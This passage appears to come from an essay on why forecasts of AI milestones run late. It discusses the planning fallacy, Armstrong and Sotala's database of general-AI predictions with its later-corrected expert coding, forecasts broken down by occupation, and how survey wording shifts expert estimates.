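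The fourth explanation is the *planning fallacy*, a term the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced in the 1970s. People underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when they know that similar tasks overran. They imagine the plan going well and give too little weight to previous delays.

The clearest case is Schaeffer's team. By 2005 they had worked on checkers for many years, and Schaeffer had already been naive about it once, yet they underestimated the remaining work by a factor of almost two. The designers of Deep Thought, who named 1992 in a forecast about their own machine, also did not foresee how long it would take to build. Dostert and Simon were likewise promoting research that they or their colleagues were doing.

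The planning fallacy fits Bellman and McCarthy less well, because neither was planning to do the work himself. Chess players and other outsiders, who had no project to finish, often made the opposite error, as Averbakh, Larsen and Hut did. In the best-documented case, the fallacy accounts for a factor of only about two, so one of the other causes probably has to contribute as well to produce a factor of four.

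### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses the largest collection of AI forecasts, a database of 257 predictions. Of these, 95 gave a date for general AI, a machine with roughly human abilities, and the most common forecast was that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years. These forecasts cannot show whether mastered problems take three to four times longer than forecast, because there is no agreement on what would count as achieving general AI.

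A missed deadline in this collection gives only a minimum for R. If general AI has still not arrived, a 20-year forecast from 1960 has an R of at least 3.3, and one from 1990 has an R of at least 1.8. These minimums differ only because the forecasts were made in different years. Nobody can calculate the final ratios until people agree that the goal has been reached.

The collection also draws heavily on a few groups of people. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts from a version of the same data and found that 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. When people who read and talk to one another give similar dates, their forecasts are not independent evidence.

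Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts' predictions looked the same as everyone else's. AI Impacts later traced this to a misread spreadsheet. One column recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", meaning unexplained expert opinion, rather than a model or an argument. The analysis used it as a record of whether the person was an expert. AI Impacts inferred this because 62 predictions had the label and 33 did not, matching the paper's counts of experts and non-experts. Five people, including Good and Kurzweil, were counted as both. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

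Armstrong then divided the forecasters by occupation, and differences appeared:

| Group | Forecast a wait of 10 to 25 years | Forecast a wait of more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

So the people trying to build general AI were the most optimistic about it, which fits both the planning fallacy and optimists being more likely to choose the field. But Armstrong described the data as "incredibly sparse", and the table doesn't show which group was right. For questions with known answers, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that subject experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

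Forecasts of when general AI will arrive depend on how the question is worded. In the 2016 survey, half of the researchers thought there was an even chance of human-level AI within 40 years. When the survey instead asked for the probability within 40 years, the median answer was 30%. The definition of general AI matters even more. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that experts' median dates differed by more than 69 years between a question about automating labour and one about machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person.
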